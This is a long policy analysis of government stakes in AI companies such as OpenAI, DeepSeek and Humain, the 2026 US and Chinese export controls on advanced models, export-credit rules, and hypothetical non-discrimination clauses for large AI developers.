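OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The talks became public in June 2026. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5 percent of the company, with other American AI companies giving similar stakes. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued OpenAI's 5 percent at $42.6 billion. It would be worth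 $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's November funding round.

No deal appears to have followed. The government could take shares in Intel because the CHIPS Act gave it money to bargain with, but a deal with AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Officials also disagreed about where the shares should go, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanting to put them into savings accounts for children and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferring a type of sovereign wealth fund (Mueller 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*).

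Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in the idea, and a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was not discussing equity with the government. In October 2026 Anthropic instead promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a company that Anthropic will wholly own, so the state would get no stake.

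Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take much larger stakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* outlines his planned American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments. The proposal has not become law, and Mueller describes Congress as largely sceptical of such a tax.

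If the tax gave the government exactly half of a company, the government would be one share short of the majority tests in the Trans-Pacific agreement, which require more than 50 percent. Russia's Finance Ministry, by comparison, owns half of Sber plus one share. The American company would still count as state-owned if the government held a majority of its board seats.

### State money in DeepSeek, Sarvam, OpenAI and xAI

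DeepSeek, a private Chinese laboratory known for its freely downloadable models, took its first outside money in June 2026. The Wire China reported talks between DeepSeek and the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The round raised more than $7 billion, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of it himself, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

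A second round in the autumn raised about $15 billion. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* adds that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. It is unclear how much of DeepSeek the state's investors own in total, or what rights came with their shares. DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a stock market listing, which could reveal some of this.

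China has also created a state company, China National Data Group, to supply AI developers with data. The group, launched in October 2026, will combine data now scattered among regions and industries and sell it. A state agency supervises the group on behalf of China's cabinet, and state telephone and power companies back it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The group is clearly state-owned, but its announced role does not include building models. If it sold hospital records to DeepSeek for half of what a foreign laboratory in China had to pay, a rule limited to AI developers would not cover that discrimination.

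Reports of a possible government stake in India's Sarvam AI were still unconfirmed in July 2026. Kalash thought even a small stake would be significant, because it would establish that a government that supplies computing power may ask for shares in return.

Foreign governments already have money in American AI labs. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined the November round too. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) also reports that Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February, a stake it expected to become SpaceX shares after the two companies merged.

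If any minority state stake makes a developer state-backed, OpenAI and xAI already qualify through stakes held by Gulf states. That is a reason to be careful with the label, which would cover both a laboratory that follows a ministry's instructions and one that sold a few shares to a foreign fund. A rule that put the same duties on both would need a better justification than the shared label.

### A public share of the gains

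The main argument for government stakes is that AI may make the owners of a few companies extremely rich while reducing what other people can earn from work. Mallaby points out that the richest 1 percent of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own only about 2.5 percent. Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on the proceeds.

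Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the American deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a narrower reason for taking shares. A government that supports a risky company with grants or guarantees loses money if the company fails but gains nothing directly if it succeeds. If the government holds shares, it can profit from the success too. When the United States rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it took rights to buy shares and later made a good profit on them.

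The sums per person are less impressive. CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share* puts the number of Americans under 18 at about 73 million. Divided among them, 5 percent of OpenAI would come to about $856 each. Mallaby estimated that 5 percent of the twelve largest American AI companies, counting giants such as Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 per child. That is a useful amount, but he doubted that one such payment could make up for a damaged career.

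People could not spend the money soon, either. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. The government could sell its shares, but a large sale would push the price down. The shares can also lose value before a sale. The Intel stake, counting all 433.3 million shares, was worth $61.7 billion at its peak on 30 June 2026, then lost 56 percent of that value in five months.

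### The shareholder that also regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when its regulators make the company less valuable. Suppose a government owns 5 percent of OpenAI, and its safety agency wants to delay a model by six months. If the delay would cut OpenAI's value by 4 percent, the government would lose $2.5 billion on paper. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" and might become less willing to enforce safety rules.

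$2.5 billion is a small sum for the US government, so the political embarrassment might matter more. The White House has publicised the rise in Intel's share price as a windfall for taxpayers, and the administration will not want to explain a fall that its own regulator caused.

A government stake can also favour one company over its rivals. Mallaby thinks OpenAI wants the government as a shareholder partly to show investors that government contracts will follow. Lenders might draw the same conclusion and charge OpenAI less interest, as they do with state companies they expect a government to rescue. Altman's proposal that every major American laboratory give the government a 5 percent stake would reduce favouritism among them, but it would not help foreign competitors. It would also give the government a financial interest in the whole domestic industry.

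Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that other governments could demand similar stakes as a condition of market access. He also expected business customers in Europe and Asia to reconsider whether American model providers were neutral.

Kalash proposes that a separate public fund with few or no votes hold the shares, to keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. He would add firm rules that a state stake brings no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government purchasing and no automatic rescue.

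The Intel deal follows half of this advice. The stake is passive on paper, but the Commerce Department holds it and also decides, through BIS, which chips American companies may export. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to include Intel in their plans for buying chips. If the report is right, giving up votes and board seats does little to stop a government from helping a company it partly owns, because the government can still use its power over other companies.

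A separate fund would at least take the shares away from the officials who make such calls. But the government as a whole would still gain when Intel's shares rose, and the president could still tell a minister to make the calls. The fund would do more to reduce a regulator's temptation to protect its own portfolio than to restrain a president who wants to advertise a profit.

### Four firms and five tests

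The table applies five tests for state companies to Humain, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Intel. The two ownership tests come from trade agreements, the public-body test from WTO rulings, the subsidy test from the EU's 2023 regulation and the headquarters test from the November 2026 American chip rule. The answers show only whether each company fits the definition, not whether the treaty or law would apply to it.

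| Test | Humain | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state has most of the shares or votes, or appoints most of the board | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
| The state controls it through a minority stake | Does not arise | Unclear | No sign of it | Probably not |
| It is a public body with governmental authority | Not from ownership alone | No clear evidence | No | No |
| It has received a foreign subsidy, from the EU's point of view | Likely, if its capital came on better than market terms | Possible | Possible, but doubtful | Arguable |
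| It has its headquarters in a country the chip rule restricts | No | Yes | No | No |

Humain and DeepSeek get opposite results on the first and last tests. Two state shareholders own all of Humain, but it can obtain American chips under licence. The chip rule restricts DeepSeek because of where it is based, even though its founder appears to control the company.

The subsidy row is the hardest to fill in. MGX's investment in OpenAI could count as a financial contribution from Abu Dhabi if the European Commission attributed the fund's decisions to the state. But private investors also bought into OpenAI, and if MGX paid the same price, OpenAI got no special benefit.

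The US government agreed to pay Intel up to $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion of it at closing, for shares that Trump valued at about $11 billion. At that valuation, Intel sold the shares too cheaply for the sale itself to look much like a subsidy. But the money began as grants, and the deal also freed Intel from the construction and production targets attached to the accelerated payments. The Commission could reasonably treat the original grants as the subsidy and the shares as a condition the government added later.

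None of these tests covers whether an official told the company what to do in a particular case. Reuters reported that Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models in June 2026 after the American government, which had no announced stake in the company, ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. American officials also influenced who ran Nvidia, a month before the Intel hearing. Nvidia's chairman told investors on 17 November that the board had no plans to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Six days later Nvidia announced his return and said that input from senior American officials had reassured the board about national security. Trump said he had persuaded the directors. Nvidia described a smaller role for the officials, but in both accounts they had more influence over its board than the Commerce Department's shares give it over Intel's.

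### Whom a conduct rule should cover

Suppose a private American laboratory with no state ownership doubles its price for a hospital in Nairobi after a call from a government official. It also doubles the price for a hospital in Mumbai, only because the customer is Indian. The rule's definition of the developers it covers determines whether either hospital has a complaint.

**The rule could cover developers by ownership.** Neither hospital could then complain. Developers would know in advance whether they were covered, but the definition would miss most state direction, and a government could stay just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would make that harder but create another problem. The rule would then cover the laboratory of a government that followed Kalash's advice and put its shares in a non-voting fund, but not a laboratory that took orders by telephone from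 a government that owned none of it.

The rules could cover any transaction that a state directs, so the Nairobi hospital could complain about one whoever owned the laboratory. This follows the 1988 ruling on Japanese chip exports, which treated government pressure on private companies as a government measure. The rules would not apply to a state-owned laboratory that makes its own decisions, which should appeal to governments that resent rules aimed at their companies.

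Official involvement is hard to prove. Intel kept notes of the Commerce Department's call in August 2025, but they became public only because a shareholder sued and a court unsealed parts of his complaint. The first press report came about ten months after the call. A hospital needs a working model sooner than that, and it can't sue on the laboratory's behalf because it owns no shares in it. The Mumbai hospital would have no case even with strong evidence, because no official was involved.

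The rules could cover every large developer. Both hospitals could then ask the laboratory to justify its price without having to prove anything about a government. The 1997 telecommunications rules took this approach, regulating suppliers with market power whether they were public or private. Covering every large developer would also end arguments about whether Abu Dhabi's money makes OpenAI state-backed.

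This option would put the largest burden on companies with no connection to any state. They would have to record why their prices differed and answer complaints from customers who had simply negotiated badly. Some might end discounts, which would raise the price for the hospital paying less without lowering it for the other. A size threshold would also exempt a small state laboratory, even if it discriminated openly. The United States would have particular reason to object, because countries with few large developers of their own could bring complaints against its private laboratories.

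The third option still seems the best of the three for treating customers equally. A private laboratory should be able to explain its prices about as easily as a state one, and unequal treatment does customers the same harm from either. The third option would not reveal state money, though. Finding that would still require questions about ownership and financing, and only some developers would have anything to report.

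## 2026: governments decide who may use the most capable models

Even a conduct rule covering every large developer, public or private, would not have protected foreign customers in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two most capable models. By the autumn China was drafting export licences for its best models. Both governments were also promoting their countries' AI to foreign governments, some of which had just seen how quickly access could end.

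### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company thought it too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and the US government test it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most powerful models to the government before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

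A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

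According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French power company could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

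The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it now collects that data, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

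### The legal basis and the objections

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific foreign buyers and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, although the type of letter is not new.

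Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown raises objections to this use of them. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and even the abandoned Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only a model's weights. Using a model over the internet does not give the user its weights or code. The department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The unpassed bill on remote access to computing power suggests that some in Congress also thought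 the department needed a new law.

The geographic scope is the hardest part to defend. The firm accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign intelligence services, because the models could reportedly find unknown flaws and write working attacks. That risk would justify blocking users in China and Russia, but it does not obviously justify blocking a hospital in Toronto. The government could argue that a Chinese agency would sign up through a Canadian company.

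Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls about a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February during a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic said the flaw in Fable 5 was minor and common to other companies' models. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress paper hostile to the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overreacted.

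### Why a duty on Anthropic would not have helped

If a conduct rule had required Anthropic to treat comparable customers equally whatever their nationality, Anthropic would have complied on 12 June, because it cut off Americans and foreigners alike. A hospital in Nairobi that used Fable 5 to read chest scans would have lost its service and had no grounds for complaint under the rule.

On 26 June Anthropic began to treat customers differently by nationality. But it would have had a good defence, because any sensible private business obeys an order backed by legal penalties. Humain would have a similar defence for turning away a Chinese customer to keep its American chips.

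A rule would reach the source of the discrimination only if it bound the government that gave the order. There are precedents in GATT's Article XVII, the 1988 GATT panel ruling on Japanese chips and China's 2001 promise not to influence its state companies' decisions. But the United States has made no equivalent promise about its own companies, and Article XVII covers only goods.

The US government could also invoke the security exception, and it would have a stronger case over a model that can write cyberattacks than it had over steel. Even so, if it had accepted a duty of this kind, it would have had to explain why it needed to exclude Canadians and give only 90 minutes' notice.

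### The unpublished American framework

The letter to Anthropic influenced other companies at once. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. It said that the government had asked for this restriction and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

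The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The framework gives companies a way to cooperate before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It explicitly does not restrict open models that have already been released, and any limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that some companies had seen the text but developers of open-source models had largely been left out.

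*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) listed what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that join may share a model with foreign governments. The administration had asked American developers not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities. It then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Business Times in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The institute had lost and regained early access without any published decision.

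The U.S. government office that tests models is also in a weak position. In November it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Attackers could use a published threshold for hacking ability to choose which models to target, and a developer might tune a model to score just below it. But a government could still publish the procedure while keeping the test questions secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a published law.

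Secrecy can also hide favouritism. An official could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, and a customer abroad would see only that one model was late. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised President Biden on technology, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

### China's draft controls

China's commerce and science ministries published their own proposal on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled technology exports, banning the export of six and requiring licences for the other 17. The banned technologies include models trained on what China calls "core data" and certain tools for writing malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

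For general-purpose models, a developer would need a licence to send the weights, source code or design abroad if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, and that four had passed the second. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the second test's threshold. The third test is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking, and a model might be tenth on one list and thirtieth on another.

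Whether a developer needs a licence would depend on how it delivers the model as well as on the model itself. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, works through four ways of supplying the same restricted model abroad. The developer would not need a licence to let a customer in Nairobi use the model over the internet from servers in China, or to supply a small version that runs on a phone. It would need one to send the customer the full weights or to run the model on its own servers in Kenya, though approval in the second case could be automatic.

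Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases could get automatic licences. This gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models cannot be sure they will be able to download the next versions.

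One part of the package took effect immediately, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies from 16 October, including those already under way. Six days later, state media reported that DeepSeek and the startup MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. A Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) expected approval before the end of the year.

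The commerce ministry says the controls are not aimed at any country, and the published draft treats all foreigners alike. This makes the draft easier to reconcile with non-discrimination than the American letter of 26 June. But officials would decide licences one at a time, so they could approve a friendly government's request and delay others.

The two governments also restricted different kinds of access. The American letter stopped people from using a model online, while China's draft leaves online use unrestricted and controls the weights, which a customer could keep running even if relations with Beijing worsened. Under the Chinese rules, a foreign hospital could easily get online access, but it would depend on a server that China could switch off.

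### What governments offer one another

The United States created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department selects packages after consulting other departments, and the selected packages get priority for federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order leaves prices to the companies and does not specify which countries qualify.

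Some companies run their own programmes. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, in coordination with the US government. It offered to help build data centres inside partner countries and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the company's network of data centres centred on the United States. OpenAI published no price list.

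China's most widely used offer is its open models, whose weights anyone can download without negotiation. Singapore's national AI programme has built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, as RUSI reports. Competition among the companies that host these models pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which also attributes part of the models' success to Chinese subsidies. Governments that also want a data centre may be able to borrow from China's state banks. The Export-Import Bank of China has traditionally made concessional loans at fixed rates of around 2 percent for up to 20 years, on condition that Chinese contractors do the work and much of the equipment comes from China.

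| Offer | Who is eligible | Price | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Countries that companies propose and US officials accept | Negotiated, with possible public finance | American export controls and security rules |
| OpenAI for Countries | Governments that OpenAI accepts | Negotiated | Investment in local data centres and in Stargate |
| Chinese downloadable models | Anyone | Free, apart from computing | The model's licence; the largest future models may need export approval |
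| Chinese infrastructure with state loans | Governments that Chinese banks will lend to | Negotiated, often with cheap credit | Chinese contractors and equipment |

Only the downloadable models are open to everyone on the same terms. A government negotiating any of the other deals cannot easily find out whether its neighbour got better terms. Reference offers solved this problem for small telephone companies in 1997, when the largest networks had to publish standard terms.

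The cheapest offer is also not necessarily the best for the buyer. A country that runs Qwen on its own servers needs engineers to maintain it and bears the risk if it gives bad medical advice. A more expensive American package might include support and security updates, but the buyer would have to trust Washington not to repeat the events of June.

### A limit on cheap export loans

Governments have already agreed to limit one kind of state support for such deals. The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, hosted by the OECD and dating from 1978, restricts the terms on which a government may finance its exporters' foreign customers. It covers loans, guarantees and insurance with repayment periods of two years or more, for services as well as goods, and applies whether the exporter is public or private.

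The buyer must pay at least 15 percent of the export contract up front. A government that lends directly at a fixed rate must charge at least a published minimum rate, calculated from its own bond yields. It must also charge a minimum premium for the risk that the borrower will not repay. Since a 2023 reform, borrowers can have up to 15 years to repay for most projects. Participants tell one another about unusually generous offers, and they may match such offers from a government outside the group.

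Suppose Kenya buys a data centre and AI services for $200 million. Under the Arrangement, it must find $30 million itself, and official credit can cover the other $170 million. If the minimum interest rate is 5 percent, Kenya pays $8.5 million in interest in the first year. A state bank outside the Arrangement could charge 2 percent, or $3.4 million, on the same $170 million, and could lend the other $30 million too. A company offering slightly worse servers might win the contract because its state bank offers better loan terms.

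The participants in the Arrangement are the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not participate, so the Arrangement does not bind the owners of Humain, Falcon, GigaChat or China Telecom's models. The United States and China began talks on a wider agreement in 2012, but the talks stopped in 2020.

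WTO rules put some limits on China's lending. The WTO's subsidy agreement prohibits some export credits with interest rates below what the lending government itself pays to borrow, but it allows credits that follow the Arrangement's interest rate rules. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to the servers but probably not to the models.

The Arrangement has gaps that matter for AI. It is not legally binding. It does not set terms for equity, or for loans that the borrower may spend on any country's products, and the American programme can draw on both. It also does not stop a state developer from selling subscriptions at a loss, because that involves no loan.

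The Arrangement's repayment limits suit power stations better than computers. A chip may be out of date in five years, so a 15-year loan could leave the buyer paying for hardware it stopped using a decade earlier. An AI version would need shorter repayment terms for chips. Still, the Arrangement shows that rival exporters can limit state-financed competition without arguing about who owns the companies, at least when they all expect to lose from undercutting each other's interest rates.

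### Goods or services

Several of these rules depend on whether a model is a good or a service. No WTO panel has decided this for AI, so the answers come from older disputes about other products.

Access to a model over the internet is almost certainly a service. In a dispute over American bans on online gambling, a WTO panel ruled in 2004 that a commitment to allow a service across borders covers delivery over the internet. Many WTO members have opened their markets for computer services, and answering queries on a remote server fits that category reasonably well.

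This classification is bad for foreign customers. GATT has a general ban on export restrictions, but GATS has no equivalent. The main duties in GATS protect foreign services and their suppliers, so they help a foreign developer trying to enter the American market much more than a Kenyan hospital that Washington forbids an American developer to serve. A Canadian company that used Fable 5 to review contracts for American law firms might have had a better claim, because it was a foreign supplier and the letter could have put it at a disadvantage against American rivals. The state trading rules cover only goods, so they would not stop a state developer from overcharging the hospital, and GATS Article VIII covers only monopolies and protected groups of suppliers.

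Downloaded weights are the most uncertain case. Software on a disc is traded as a good. WTO members began discussing in 1998 whether the same software becomes a service when downloaded, and they have never agreed. The EU has argued that downloads are services, while the United States has been more open to treating them like goods.

If model weights are goods, GATT's ban on export restrictions applies to China's proposed licences, and China would need an exception. GATT's Article XVII would also bar a state developer from favouring one foreign buyer over another. If weights are services, there would be little basis for a claim under either rule.

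For some purposes, the CPTPP avoids the question of whether software is a good or a service. It protects "digital products", including computer programs, and a note to the definition leaves their classification open. But the clause stops a member from treating another member's products worse than its own, and does not oblige anyone to export them.

When a data centre is sold with models, the servers are goods, while building the centre, running it and providing the models are services. In a 1997 dispute over bananas, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a single government measure can fall under both the goods agreement (GATT) and the services agreement (GATS), so a complainant need not choose between them.

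A state seller can hide a discount by bundling servers with models and support. Suppose the package is worth $100 million, with $70 million for the servers and $30 million for the models and support. If the seller used state money to cut the server price by $30 million, a foreign server maker could use the WTO's subsidy rules against it. The seller could instead charge the full $70 million for the servers and give away the models and support. The buyer would pay the same, but the subsidy would now be on the models and support, which those rules probably do not cover. The server maker could argue that models available free only to buyers of those servers are really a discount on the servers, and a WTO panel might well agree.

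| What is sold | Likely treatment | If the seller's government blocks the export | If a state developer favours one foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access | Service | Weak claim for a customer's government | No general WTO duty unless GATS Article VIII applies |
| Downloaded weights | Unsettled | A GATT claim if they are goods | An Article XVII claim if they are goods |
| Data centre with models | Both | Strongest for the hardware | Article XVII for the hardware |

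The same model can therefore come with different duties depending on how a customer receives it. A developer that is free to choose the delivery method could pick the one with the fewest duties. For most models that would be online access, which also makes customers most dependent on the developer.

### Allies first, or access for everyone

A government that controls a dangerous model has good reasons to let its allies use it before others. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, and an ally with early access can patch its power grid before the model spreads. Allied governments can share intelligence about misuse and enforce each other's export controls. When computing power is scarce, a government may prefer to give it to countries that would help in a crisis. RUSI criticizes secret criteria but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts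 and giving them wider access to the most capable models.

Preferring allies can also be useful diplomacy. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups, which gave those in the middle group a reason to tighten their controls in the hope of better access to chips. But this works only if a country can find out what it must do to qualify, and the American framework for models does not list the requirements.

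The June letter treated British and Canadian users the same as Chinese ones, so it did not favour allies. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that month, while the models were still off, and received no clear assurance. Since then, governments that had been content to rent American models have had more reason to pay for alternatives. RUSI lists an EU plan for technological sovereignty, a British industry project to build a "fully sovereign" model, and Latin America's Latam-GPT, which began earlier.

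States that depend on foreign models argue instead for access that a foreign government cannot withdraw for political reasons. Once their hospitals, tax offices and courts have built their work around a model, losing it costs far more than the subscription, and most of these states could not train a competitive replacement. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building, with more than 140 sponsors, that called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. The resolution is not binding, and the licensing plan of China, its lead sponsor, shows how easily China could limit access itself.

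Nuclear fuel offers a partial precedent for a guarantee. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose normal supply fails. A state must meet safeguards conditions to draw on it. Unlike stored uranium, a model kept in reserve would become outdated, and it would still need chips and staff to run it.

Promises from companies give customers limited protection. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. That promise is useful, since Anthropic did not challenge the June letter in court, but a court case can take months and the order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

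A promise of permanent access to every new model is unrealistic, because no government will commit to exporting a system whose dangers it has not yet seen. A developer facing such a duty might also delay releases everywhere. Dependent states have a stronger claim to keep the models they already use. Anthropic's older models continued to work throughout June, and a government could usually guarantee such continued access to friendly and unfriendly countries without giving anyone a new ability.

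## What a conduct rule for state-owned AI developers would have to say now

A country that wants its hospitals to keep access to the AI models they depend on needs terms it can enforce. The eight clauses below are hypothetical, but they adapt duties that governments have already accepted for telephone networks, state traders and export loans.

Suppose a group of governments adopts the clauses as a treaty and writes them into national law. The clauses apply to every large developer, public or private, and do not restrict who owns it. Governments still accept state ownership in new agreements. The agreement between Britain and India lets both sides set up and keep state companies (the UK government's *UK India CETA Chapter 17 State Owned Enterprises*), as does the agreement between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur (the Brazilian government's *State-Owned Enterprises, Enterprises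 Granted Exclusive or Special Privileges*).

### Clause 1: a published offer

> A developer must publish standard terms for each model it sells, including the price, usage limits, model version and notice period for changes. It may refuse a customer only for a published reason, such as a serious risk of misuse or a failed security check, and must explain a refusal on request.

The reference offer comes from the 1997 telecommunications rules, which also contain a precedent for the duty to explain a refusal. Under the *Telecommunications Services Reference Paper*, a government must publish its licensing criteria and the time it normally takes to decide on a licence, and must give a rejected applicant its reasons on request.

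Deciding how much a developer should reveal about refusals is hard, because "misuse risk" is vague enough to justify turning anyone away, but detailed criteria would help an attacker pass the check. The developer could publish the categories of refusal and the procedure but keep the tests confidential. A hospital that fails a security check should learn that shared passwords were the problem, so that it can fix them. A buyer suspected of writing malware does not need to know which queries raised the suspicion, but an independent reviewer should be able to read the file.

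A developer could also use a shortage of computing power as an excuse. The 1997 rules require objective, timely, transparent and non-discriminatory procedures for allocating scarce resources such as radio frequencies. A developer could likewise publish the rules for its queue, such as serving emergency services first and other customers in the order they apply.

A few large sellers can use published prices to match one another instead of competing. The clause can reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish only their standard prices and to report individual discounts to the reviewer in confidence. Rivals would then know the standard prices but would still have to guess what each customer pays.

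### Clause 2: equal terms for comparable customers

> A developer must offer comparable customers the same terms, whatever their nationality. It may charge a different price, require a different safeguard or refuse to sell if it can show a commercial or safety reason.

This follows the trans-Pacific agreement, which bans discrimination but allows different terms for commercial reasons. The EU–Mercosur chapter requires commercial behaviour but adds no ban on discrimination to the older WTO duties it reaffirms. An AI customer relying on that chapter might have to prove that a laboratory's terms made no business sense, which is harder than showing that another customer got better terms.

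Safety checks make it difficult to say which customers are comparable. Suppose two hospitals want the same model, but only one can verify the identity of every user. If customers are comparable only when they have passed the same checks, a developer can avoid any comparison by designing a check that one country's customers cannot pass, such as requiring an identity card that only the developer's own government issues. If comparability doesn't depend on the checks, the developer has to treat a hospital and a criminal front company alike.

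A better approach is to compare customers by what they want to buy, and to treat safety as a possible justification for different terms. Two hospitals that want the same model version in similar volumes are comparable. If the developer offers one of them worse terms, it must show that the hospital's weaker security explains the difference, and that a domestic hospital with the same weakness would have been offered the same terms. The developer bears the burden of proof because it holds the evidence.

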